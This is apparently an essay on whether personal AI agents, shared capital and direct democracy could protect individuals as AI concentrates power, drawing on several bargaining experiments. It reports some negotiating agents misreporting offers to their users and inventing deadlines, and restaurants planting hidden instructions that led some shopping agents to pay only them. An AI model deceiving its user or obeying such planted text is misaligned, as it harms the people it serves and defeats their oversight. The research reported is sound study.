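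But those protections take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that legislation is often slow for good reasons, because "governments have grave powers", but that AI can change completely in the years Congress takes to act. Courts can also be slow. In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill too weak.

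Having to convince a judge first would make this power hard to abuse, but it would also delay its use. The law could instead allow an immediate short pause and require a court to confirm or end it within days.

Who receives the information also matters. If evaluators reported only to the president's officials, those officials would gain an advantage over everyone else. If evaluators also reported to Congress, the courts and state governments, a company would find it harder to hide a danger, and the president would find it harder to use the information selectively. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes spreading authority in a similar way, with checks and balances among the public, the state, companies and AI systems.

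These checks don't help much if the government and the companies want the same thing. At the White House in September, the president, who would have to stop a dangerous company, praised the companies' executives for the growth they would bring and signed the same pledge they did.

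## Would AI of their own protect individuals?

People could also have AI of their own, instead of relying on governments and companies to restrain each other. Some writers would give everyone a personal agent, an AI that serves one person and is loyal to that person, not to the company that runs it. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) imagines such agents as "our faithful representatives", which could negotiate and check things cheaply on people's behalf.

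### The case for individuals

Power is hard to capture when many people hold it. A company has to win over three people to control a commission of five, but about half a million to control a decision that a million people each make for themselves. This protection disappears if most of them rely on AI agents from the same two or three companies, because whoever controls those companies can influence them all at once.

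People also know things about their own lives that no official can know. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity, borrows this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The essay gives the example of diesel fumes on a street where a child has asthma. A general ban treats that street like every other, and an essential delivery like a trivial one.

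Sharing power widely also lets more kinds of values shape the future. Suppose one person in 10,000 has an important moral insight that everyone else has missed. A ruling group of 25 would almost certainly not include such a person. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone dangerous. The table is based on the assumption that one person in a million would cause a catastrophe if they could.

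| People who share power | Chance that at least one has the insight | Chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

With these made-up rates, 10,000 people are much better than 25, but increasing the number to a million adds more danger than insight if any one of them could cause the catastrophe alone. A vote or a company share doesn't give anyone that ability, so the case for spreading votes and shares is stronger than the case for spreading the means to make weapons.

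Diversity also has more ordinary drawbacks. People with different values take longer to agree and are more likely to fight. But they can often trade, each giving way on what matters less to them.

### What a personal agent could do

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) contrast AI agents that work for the technology companies controlling them ("platform agents") with agents that represent their users, as a lawyer should represent a client ("agent advocates"). They expect platform agents to be the default, because the large companies already have the users and the data, and need to recoup their spending on AI. An advocate could browse a shop's website without letting the shop track its user, combine the feeds of several social networks, or handle the work of switching to a competitor.

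*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes how agents could help voters. An agent could compare a politician's claim with the evidence and with what the politician said last year, which would give politicians a reason to avoid dubious claims. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which those who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. People who used an ordinary web search improved about as much, so AI's main advantage may be that it takes less effort. In the example based on Downs's model, studying the parties was worth one cent to a voter, so an agent that did it for less than a cent, without taking the voter's time, would make it worthwhile.

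Some of this doesn't require an agent for every citizen. In Brazil in 2016, activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, Rosie, looks for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes what it finds.

Krier is most interested in bargaining. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict with a private deal. Suppose a factory would gain $1.5 million by polluting more, and each of 10,000 residents would accept $100 to put up with it. A payment between $1 million and $1.5 million, shared among the residents, would leave everyone better off. But if reaching each resident and agreeing terms costs another $100, negotiating adds $1 million and the deal falls through. If agents could negotiate for one cent per resident, the negotiations would cost only $100 in total. The residents'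 agents could also form a coalition within moments and refuse together, which would give the residents far more influence than refusing one by one.

A single resident might still demand a fortune, knowing that the deal needs everyone's consent. Krier suggests that residents privately state the least they would accept, and software then combines these figures into one offer that pays everyone the same. Exaggerating would then risk losing the deal. But if everyone has to agree, the resident with the highest minimum sets the price and can still gain by raising it. Krier would discourage this by taxing people on the sums they claim.

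Bargaining also favours the rich, because someone whose rent is due may accept $100 to put up with dirtier air when a wealthier person would refuse. Krier acknowledges that the outcome depends on which rights each person starts with, and leaves the choice of those rights to democratic politics. Governments could also provide a basic agent to people who can't afford one, much as they provide public defenders.

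Personal agents would still need institutions, because courts have to enforce their deals and no agent can bargain with someone who wants to release a pathogen. Krier also discusses Acemoglu's argument that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power later, since nobody can enforce a contract against them. Krier replies that public records of what agents negotiate would make abuse more politically damaging. This works only while voters and courts can punish rulers. Personal agents may therefore protect people better against an unfair company than against a government that no longer needs its citizens.

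A government could also use agents against people. East Germany's secret police had about one employee or informant for every 60 people, and Page warns that AI could give every citizen a watcher. Personal agents could make this surveillance easier, because they would hold more information about their users than most informants could gather. A government might demand those records from the companies that store them.

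### How much the side with the weaker agent loses

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had AI models bargain over real products, from electronics to property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. The study compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which a weaker model took one side.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude in December 2025 which of their belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy, and their agents then traded without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. In two parallel versions of the market, Anthropic secretly gave each person, at random, either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest.

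| Goods | Buyer with the weaker agent | Seller with the weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics, vehicles and property | Pays 1–2% more | Receives 7–14% less |
| Employees' belongings | Pays $2.45 more | Receives $2.68 less |

The average price in Anthropic's market was about $20, so buyers and sellers lost about 12 to 13 per cent. Second-hand goods have no fixed price, which may have left more room for a skilled bargainer. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

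Even a small fall in price can remove most of a seller's profit. If a product costs 80 to supply and normally sells for 100, a price 14 per cent lower cuts the profit from 20 to 6. Zhu and colleagues also found that the seller's agent mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the seller's model altered the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model altered it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. This is more reassuring for shoppers than for workers, who are the sellers when they negotiate their pay.

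A 2 per cent loss on $20,000 of annual purchases is $400, which many people would overlook. A company that gained this much from each of a million customers would earn an extra $400 million a year.

The people in Anthropic's experiment did overlook it. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one version of the market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants worked for an AI company, so most customers would probably do no better. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to its results, which suggests that people can't make up for a weaker model by giving it tougher instructions.

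Besides the quality of agents, *Agentic Inequality* (2025) considers who has access to them at all and how many each person or organisation can run. A company may run thousands, and companies also benefit from cheaper bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes how a firm could use agents to bargain with suppliers that it can't now afford to negotiate with one by one. Small suppliers that now get standard terms might then each face a skilled negotiator.

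These experiments compared strong agents with weak ones, but most people today have no agent. Someone with a mediocre agent could lose out to a company with a better one and still get a better deal than they would have by bargaining alone.

### Mistakes, tricks and the person in charge

An agent can also cost its user money even when its opponent is no better. Zhu and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its user's budget in almost 12 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price.

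In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. An order benefited the customer only if it included everything they had asked for. When the search tool supplied the three best matches, the leading models came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, showing agents 100 restaurants instead of three cut customers' total benefit by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 set to reason very little, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

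All the models also chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and almost never chose the third. In such a market, a restaurant gains more by replying quickly than by cooking well or charging less. A large company with fast computers could easily take advantage of this.

Some of the restaurants tried to trick the agents with fake awards or with hidden instructions to ignore competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the tricks. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the restaurants that used hidden instructions. Better models have come out since, so agents that people can afford may now be harder to fool, but the people who write the tricks have better models too.

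It's unclear how closely people should supervise their agents. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, another AI model played a user who guided one side's agent and had to approve the deal. That side earned 13.7 per cent more on average than when its agent worked alone from a written description of what the user wanted. A conversation at the start alone produced about half of this gain, while a user who only said things like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

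Most of the gain probably came at the other side's expense. It was largest in games about a price or dividing money, and there was no clear gain in the two games where both sides could benefit by trading goods they valued differently. If both sides had active users, much of the advantage might cancel out.

The agents also mistreated their own users in 14.3 per cent of the games with a user. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal in two minutes unless its user objected, although the game had no time limit. This behaviour didn't lead to better results, so it seems to have been a fault rather than a bargaining tactic, and someone who judges an agent only by its results could miss it.

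Real people may be less helpful than simulated ones. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. They could get advice from an AI, have it coach them, or let it act for them. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own, but people who received them as advice often changed or ignored them. There was only suggestive evidence that letting the AI act worked best. A sensible compromise might be for users to explain in detail what they want at the start and then interfere less.

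Agents may also find it hard to organise without help. Imas and Krishnan gave each agent one good and had it look for another, so the agents had to find trades that suited everyone involved. With only 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Neither a central planner nor letting the agents write IOUs helped much. When the researchers added an exchange that used money, every agent got the good it was looking for. Krier's coalition of 10,000 residents would probably need a similar institution, and whoever ran it would gain power over the residents.

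### When can many small holders keep their share?

Suppose everyone has a good and loyal agent. One way to think about what happens next is the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2019. Christiano was concerned with AI systems that have goals of their own. The assumption is that people with equally capable AI and similar resources could do anything such a system could do to gain influence. If people start with most of the world's resources, they should therefore keep most of the influence.

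The name comes from game theory. In some games an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any move and then copy that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

The same reasoning applies to individuals and organisations. If households own 60 per cent of all wealth and companies own the other 40, and households can copy every investment and tactic the companies use, the split should stay the same.

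This requires households to have AI as good as the companies' AI. Suppose households and companies each start with half the capital and reinvest all their returns, but the companies' better AI earns them 8 per cent a year while households earn 5 per cent. After 30 years, the households' share has fallen to 30 per cent.

It also requires strategies to work on a small scale. Someone with $1,000 can copy a company's share purchases, but can't build a ten-millionth of a $10 billion data centre. Ten million people could pool their money to build one, but they would need managers, who would hold much of the power the scheme was supposed to spread.

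People must also want to keep their influence. A company can reinvest nearly all its profit, while most households spend most of their income. People might also give an AI project control of their money because it seems like a good idea at the time, or because someone persuades them to. An agent that faithfully carries out its user's mistakes will fall behind one with a more careful owner. But if an agent overrules its user whenever it predicts a mistake, the user no longer controls it.

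Two sides with the same abilities can still end up unequal if one is more willing to risk disaster. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* gives an example with two players, A and B. Winning is worth 3 to either player, and disaster is worth 0 to both. A also gets 2 if B wins, while B gets nothing if A wins. The players take turns, and each can press a button, pass or surrender. The button gives whoever presses it a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise destroys both. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

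1. If B gets a turn, B presses the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing.
2. A can therefore expect only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing.
3. Pressing the button first would give A 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
4. Surrendering gives A 2, so A surrenders.

A has the same options as B and moves first, but gives in because A cares about avoiding disaster. Individuals may be in A's position when they face a ruthless government or company. They need food, clean air and physical safety, which makes them easier to threaten than an organisation with copies of its AI in several countries.

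Threats are weaker when they are easy to defend against. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease. These would help people with small holdings keep what they have, but wouldn't give them the advantages of scale.

The strategy-stealing assumption is therefore most plausible for activities such as getting legal advice, comparing prices and buying shares, where a small holder can do much the same as a large one, and least plausible for building the most capable AI or using force.

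### Who does the agent work for?

A personal agent is of little use if websites block it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms of service, and that platforms often treat a customer's agent like a malicious bot. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its agents' access to Amazon's site. According to the paper, a legal standard is forming in that case that would require an agent to have permission from both the user and the platform. A shop could then refuse every agent that compares prices and admit only its own.

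Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Agents would have to identify themselves and their purpose, and platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents. A platform could restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, such as overloaded servers, and would have to use the least restrictive means. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that the effects of agents on markets will depend on whether they work within one platform or across many.

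An agent that can access every service may still serve the company that rents it out. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for an agent that handles $20,000 of spending a year. The subscription brings the company $240 a year, but a 5 per cent commission from sellers would bring it $1,000. A legal duty of loyalty would forbid the company to let such payments influence the agent, much as a lawyer may not secretly take money from the other side.

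Krier expects agents' loyalty to come mainly from competition, because users will quickly identify agents that exploit them and leave. But in the experiments so far, Anthropic's employees didn't notice that they had a weaker agent, and most people who used a biased shopping assistant didn't notice the bias. Enforcing a duty of loyalty would therefore require outside testers. They could give an agent the same shopping task many times, change only which seller pays the agent's owner, and check whether the recommendation changes. Some failures would remain, because researchers can't yet guarantee that an agent is loyal even when its developer wants it to be.

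Users also need to be able to switch agents. Krier assumes that the barriers to switching will almost disappear. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to grow, because an agent that someone has used for years will give much better service than a new one. They want governments to apply data-portability rules to agents from the start. To be useful, such rules would have to cover both old conversations and what the agent has learned about its user, and require a format that a rival's agent can read. The exported file would also be valuable to a thief or a secret police force, so the user should decide where to keep it.

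Open-weight models offer a stronger guarantee. If someone runs a model on their own computer, no company can change its instructions, read its records or withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues consider such models essential for this reason, but point out that the models still depend on the companies that release them. Meta and Google are unlikely to welcome agents that use their models to take revenue from them, and Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules. Anyone who trains a model could also give it a hidden loyalty before releasing it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democracies to fund public models, and to make computing power affordable for people whose computers are too weak to run them.

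Most people would still not run their own agent, and Kapoor and colleagues expect small companies to build agents for them on open models. These companies would also be tempted to take commissions, and could become platforms themselves. Open-weight models also carry dangers, since criminals can download them too.

Even people who never use an open-weight agent could benefit from having the option. If its deals are 2 per cent worse than the best rented agent's, an informed user has reason to switch once the rented agent's owner takes more than about 2 per cent. But users can know when to switch only if someone measures and publishes how much the owners of rented agents take.

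## Would a share of capital or a more direct say protect individuals?

A personal agent can bargain only with what its user has. If AI took over most work, people who own no capital could no longer threaten to resign or strike, so their agents would have little to offer. Some proposals would therefore give people a share of the capital that earns the income. Others would let people vote on laws directly, instead of only choosing a government every few years.

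### Cash, a public fund or shares of one's own

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals by how much control they give people over capital.

With a basic income, the state taxes the owners of capital and pays everyone cash. People influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state itself owns shares and uses the returns to pay dividends or fund public services. It can vote at shareholders' meetings, and it still gets its dividends if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, each person owns shares and, if those shares carry votes, can vote at the meetings without going through the state.

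| Proposal | Who controls the capital | Who could end the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Private owners, within the law | A government that changes the budget |
| Public fund | The fund's managers and the politicians who appoint them | A legislature that spends the money on something else |
| Shares owned outright | The owners, if the shares carry votes | A government that taxes or seizes the shares, a company that stops paying dividends, or owners who sell |

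Trammell and Ho also imagine giving each citizen a machine with a kill switch, so that people could stop production much as strikers do. They warn that this could be immensely risky, and offer the idea mainly to show how far such control could go.

### What a dividend would buy

Suppose that capital earns 60 per cent of national income and a public fund owns 10 per cent of all capital. The fund then receives 6 per cent of national income. If national income is $90,000 per person, that comes to $5,400 per person a year.

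This would help people, but it would not make up for a large fall in wages. Workers in the US now receive about 60 per cent of national income. If their share fell to 40 per cent and income stayed at $90,000 per person, wages would fall from $54,000 to $36,000 per person, and the $5,400 dividend would replace less than a third of the loss. Making up the whole loss would require the fund to own a third of all capital, or the economy to grow by about 30 per cent. People who lost their jobs would have only the dividend. The dividend would be smaller if companies reinvested part of their profits, although the fund's shares should then rise in value.

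Capital's share may never rise that far. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four scenarios without saying how likely each one is. The most extreme is the only one in which all the additional income goes to owners of capital, specifically those among the richest fifth of people.

The dividend also gives people little control over companies, because the holders of the other 90 per cent of shares can outvote the fund. Norway's public fund owned about 1 per cent of Tesla in November 2025, when it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. More than 75 per cent of the votes were in favour.

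If individuals owned the shares, many would probably not vote. Brav, Cain and Zytnick found in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (2022) that individual investors in US companies vote only about a third of their shares. Downs's reasoning about elections also applies, since studying a company's affairs takes time and one small shareholder almost never changes the result. People who own shares through an index fund usually leave the voting to the fund's managers. A personal agent could study the proposals and vote for its user, so millions of small shareholders might together affect the results. But they still could not outvote the founder at a company like Meta, where the founder controls most of the votes.

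### What politicians and AI companies propose

The largest proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026. It would require companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue to give a public fund half their shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the fund, halving the stake of every existing owner.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Sanders's office estimates that 5 per cent of the fund's value could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged many AI companies don't make a profit yet, and describes the bill as unlikely to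 pass a Republican Congress.

In April OpenAI proposed a national fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns to citizens. The Next Web (2026) reported that AI companies would provide some of the initial money. By July OpenAI had also suggested that the government take a stake in it and in other AI companies. Tom's Hardware valued a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $42.6 billion. That is about $125 per American, and if the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value annually, each person would get about $6 a year. Talks were at an early stage, and no other company had agreed to take part.

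In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) prefers accounts that individuals own. The US government has begun putting money into investment accounts for newborn children, and Anthropic would extend these accounts to young adults and workers whose jobs AI threatens, and eventually to all working-age adults. Shares in AI companies could provide some of the money. Anthropic lists basic income and public wealth funds only as possible responses to much higher unemployment.

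Anthropic wants the accounts to start before jobs disappear, because investments need time to grow. But a single $1,000 deposit growing by 7 per cent a year would be worth only about $3,400 after 18 years. Replacing a wage would require far larger deposits.

Other countries are discussing similar ideas. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

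### When the state profits from AI companies

A government that owns part of the AI industry has a reason to protect it. If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and voters might see their payments fall. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government an interest in decisions about limiting the release of the company's models. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want such a fund partly as insurance against regulation.

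Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of government stakes. Sanders likewise values the shares mainly for their votes, which he says would give the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

Under his bill, though, a commission of seven people would cast those votes instead of citizens, and it would also choose as many directors of each company as its shares allowed. If all seven took part, four of them could decide how to vote half the shares in every leading American AI company. For anyone worried about a head of government teaming up with an AI company, this is a dangerous arrangement.

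As safeguards, the bill allows no more than four commissioners from the same party, lets the president remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, and requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter. But the president would choose commissioners from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, so a party that controlled both chambers and the presidency would control all the appointments. It would still need three commissioners from outside the party, but they could be sympathetic independents. Norway avoids much of this danger by barring its fund from owning more than 10 per cent of a listed company.

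### Could people keep the payments?

The main objection to basic income is that people without bargaining power may not be able to keep it. If the rich and the state no longer needed workers, they might keep paying for a while out of habit or principle, but nobody could make them continue.

Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many retired and disabled people. They also argue that taxpayers can hold one another to such an arrangement. If one rich person stops paying, courts funded by the others' taxes make that person pay, so each keeps paying. But a shock or a new deal among the rich could end the arrangement, and the people who receive the money would have little say in it.

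Alaska's record supports both sides. Its Permanent Fund, which the state built from oil revenue, has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982, but politicians decide how large it is. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half of the money for it. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could, because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, which legislators have to approve each year like any other spending. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, the payment was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off sum for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025. The bill would give Congress the same power over the size of the dividend it proposes.

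Norway's fund helps finance the state budget, and parliament decides how to spend the money. The fund pays individuals nothing, and no Norwegian can withdraw a share of it or leave one to a child.

Shares that people own individually should be harder to take away than payments. A legislature can cut a payment with one line in a budget, but to seize shares it usually has to pass a law that every owner will notice, and in many countries it must also compensate them. People can demand strong legal protection for their shares while employers still need their work, but they may not be able to later.

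Individual ownership still depends on courts and elections. In 2010 Hungary's government told about 3 million people to move their private pension savings to the state or lose most of their future state pension. Nearly all of them did, and the state gained about $14 billion. A government can also tax the dividends without taking the shares.

People can lose their shares by selling them, too. In the early 1990s Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers for very little, and company managers and wealthy investors ended up with much of the industry. A ban on selling would prevent this. The US Congress imposed one in 1971 when it gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional corporations. But people who can't sell their shares can't use that wealth in an emergency. Anthropic wants account holders to be able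 to withdraw money for retraining or moving house, which would help them find work but leave them with less capital.

### The case for voting on laws directly

People could also use their votes more directly. In an election, each voter has to accept a party's whole programme, and this can produce results that most voters don't want. Suppose five people care equally about three issues, and each votes for the party they agree with on two or more of them. The table shows which party's policy each person prefers on each issue.

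| Voter | Taxes | Housing | Transport | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | B | B | B | A |

A party can win an election even when, on each issue, most voters prefer the other party's policy. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. A separate vote on each issue would give the majority what it wants.

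Separate votes can also contradict each other. Suppose one person wants more public spending and higher taxes, another wants less spending and lower taxes, and a third wants more spending and lower taxes. Two of the three will vote for more spending and two will vote for lower taxes, so the government has to borrow, which only the third person wanted. A legislature can weigh the two decisions together.

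Direct votes also take up much of people's time. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes to solve this by giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. The agent would learn its owner's views, read every proposed law and vote on it. Owners could decide how much freedom to give their agents, and could step in and vote themselves whenever they wanted.

This needs agents that predict their owners' views well. Gudiño and colleagues (2024) trained language models on Brazilians' preferences among policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models correctly predicted 69 to 76 per cent of choices that were not in their training data, and were most accurate for liberal and university-educated people. Today's models would probably do better, but even small differences in accuracy could matter.

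Suppose 52 per cent of people support a law, and everyone has an AI agent that votes for them. If each agent has a 76 per cent chance of voting as its owner would, the law gets about 51 per cent of the vote and passes. But if that chance falls to 69 per cent for supporters only, the law gets about 47 per cent and fails. This could happen without anyone rigging the vote, but a company could also do it deliberately by making its agents slightly worse at representing one side.

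Lavi discusses three other dangers:

- **Populism.** People can be misled, and so can the agents that read the same media. Lavi would make basic constitutional rules harder to change than ordinary laws, and might let citizens choose their agents' sources.
- **Privacy.** Lavi argues that banks and armies manage to protect their secrets, and that people care less about political anonymity than they used to. This is a weak answer, because the secret ballot also stops employers and parties from buying votes or punishing people for them. If an agent keeps a record of how it voted, an employer could demand to see it.
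- **Power.** Leaders would have to build the system and then give up their own power to it. Lavi admits that this makes the proposal almost paradoxical, but thinks it worth developing even if the chance of success is small.

### AI that helps people agree

Other projects keep people in the discussion and use AI to help them reach agreement. Tessler and colleagues tested a system called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of British participants discussed political questions in three steps:

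1. Each person privately wrote down an opinion.
2. The AI drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one most likely to have broad support.
3. The members criticised the statement, and the AI revised it.

People preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion than before. The human mediators were other participants, so professionals might have done better. The successful statements took account of minority objections while reflecting what most members thought. This is encouraging, but a small group agreeing on a paragraph is very different from people agreeing on a law that costs some of them money.

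Governments have used a simpler tool, Polis. As Lavi describes, participants write short statements, and others click to agree, disagree or pass. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support across the groups. Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber, and the rules that followed reflected several points of agreement, such as proper insurance for passengers. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on ideas for the area's future, and Google's AI helped summarise the results.

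These tools can reveal agreement that elections and angry debates hide. But participants volunteer, so they may not be representative of the public. The officials who organise the discussion also choose the question and can usually ignore the result. Citizens have more power where they can put a law on the ballot themselves.

### How organised groups could capture direct democracy

Many Swiss and American voters already have this right. The political scientist David Altman has found that such votes can work as a safety valve when governments ignore people, but he warns in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that AI could turn these votes into a source of instability.

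He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system with secret backers finds widespread anxiety about immigration and the economy. It drafts a law for mass deportations, identifies likely supporters and directs volunteers to collect their signatures. This takes days, when it once took activists years. Thousands of fake personas then argue for the law online. It passes with 58 per cent of the vote, and a constitutional crisis and violence follow.

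The scenario is invented, but experiments make parts of it plausible. Chatbots have changed people's minds about a little-known ballot measure and persuaded people to sign petitions. The least plausible part is persuasion by fake personas, because AI has been most persuasive when people agreed to talk to it, and hidden remarks have hardly worked.

Signature rules are supposed to show that an idea has real support, but they also make campaigns expensive. Suppose a measure needs 500,000 signatures and each costs $10 to collect. If AI cut the cost to $2 each, a group that could previously afford one measure could afford five. Cheaper campaigns would help small groups of volunteers as well as the rich. But a group that no longer needs many volunteers can get a law onto the ballot without building a movement whose members have debated it.

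Altman proposes watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms that serve the public interest, and independent audits of algorithms. Watermarks would do little against a group that ran an open-weight model without watermarking its output. A public platform could do more by giving opponents of a measure the same help with research and writing as its sponsors.

Another remedy is to have ordinary citizens examine a measure before everyone votes. Oregon has done this for some measures since 2010. A panel of about 20 randomly chosen voters spends several days questioning both sides, then writes a page for the official voters' pamphlet. An organised group can't lobby the panel's members in advance, because it doesn't know who they will be. But if AI led to ten times as many measures, the state would have to pay for ten times as many panels, and voters would have ten times as many pages to read.

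## Does giving everyone capable AI create worse dangers?

Unlike votes and shares, capable AI might help someone build a weapon. If one person in a million would cause mass harm given the means, a billion people with such AI would include about a thousand such people. This is a serious objection to giving everyone capable AI, even for someone who distrusts every government and company.

### If mass destruction became easy

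In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom argues that no government could keep an easy method secret for long, because other scientists would work it out. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

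The hypothesis is that some future technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals from causing harm and at cooperating with one another. Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

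The damage one attack can do matters as much as the number of people who can attempt it. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could use that year to make a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy. The lack of a trend is somewhat reassuring, but a sudden discovery might come without one.

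### How many people, and how good a defence

Suppose N people have the means to cause a catastrophe, a share p of them would try, and defences stop a share d of attempts. The expected number of successful attacks is N × p × (1 − d). The table shows the chance of at least one success if p is one in a million.

| People with the means | Expected attackers | No defence | Defences stop 99% | Defences stop 99.99% |
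|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10% |

If 100 times as many people have the means to attack, and attacks rise in proportion, a defence that stops 99 per cent of them leaves as many successful attacks as before. The risk also accumulates over time, so a 1 per cent risk each year becomes about 40 per cent over 50 years.

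Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the potential attackers to give up might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. Going from 1,000 attackers to 500 prevents devastation only if causing it would take more than 500.

### What AI adds in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little experience had eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

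Of the people with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

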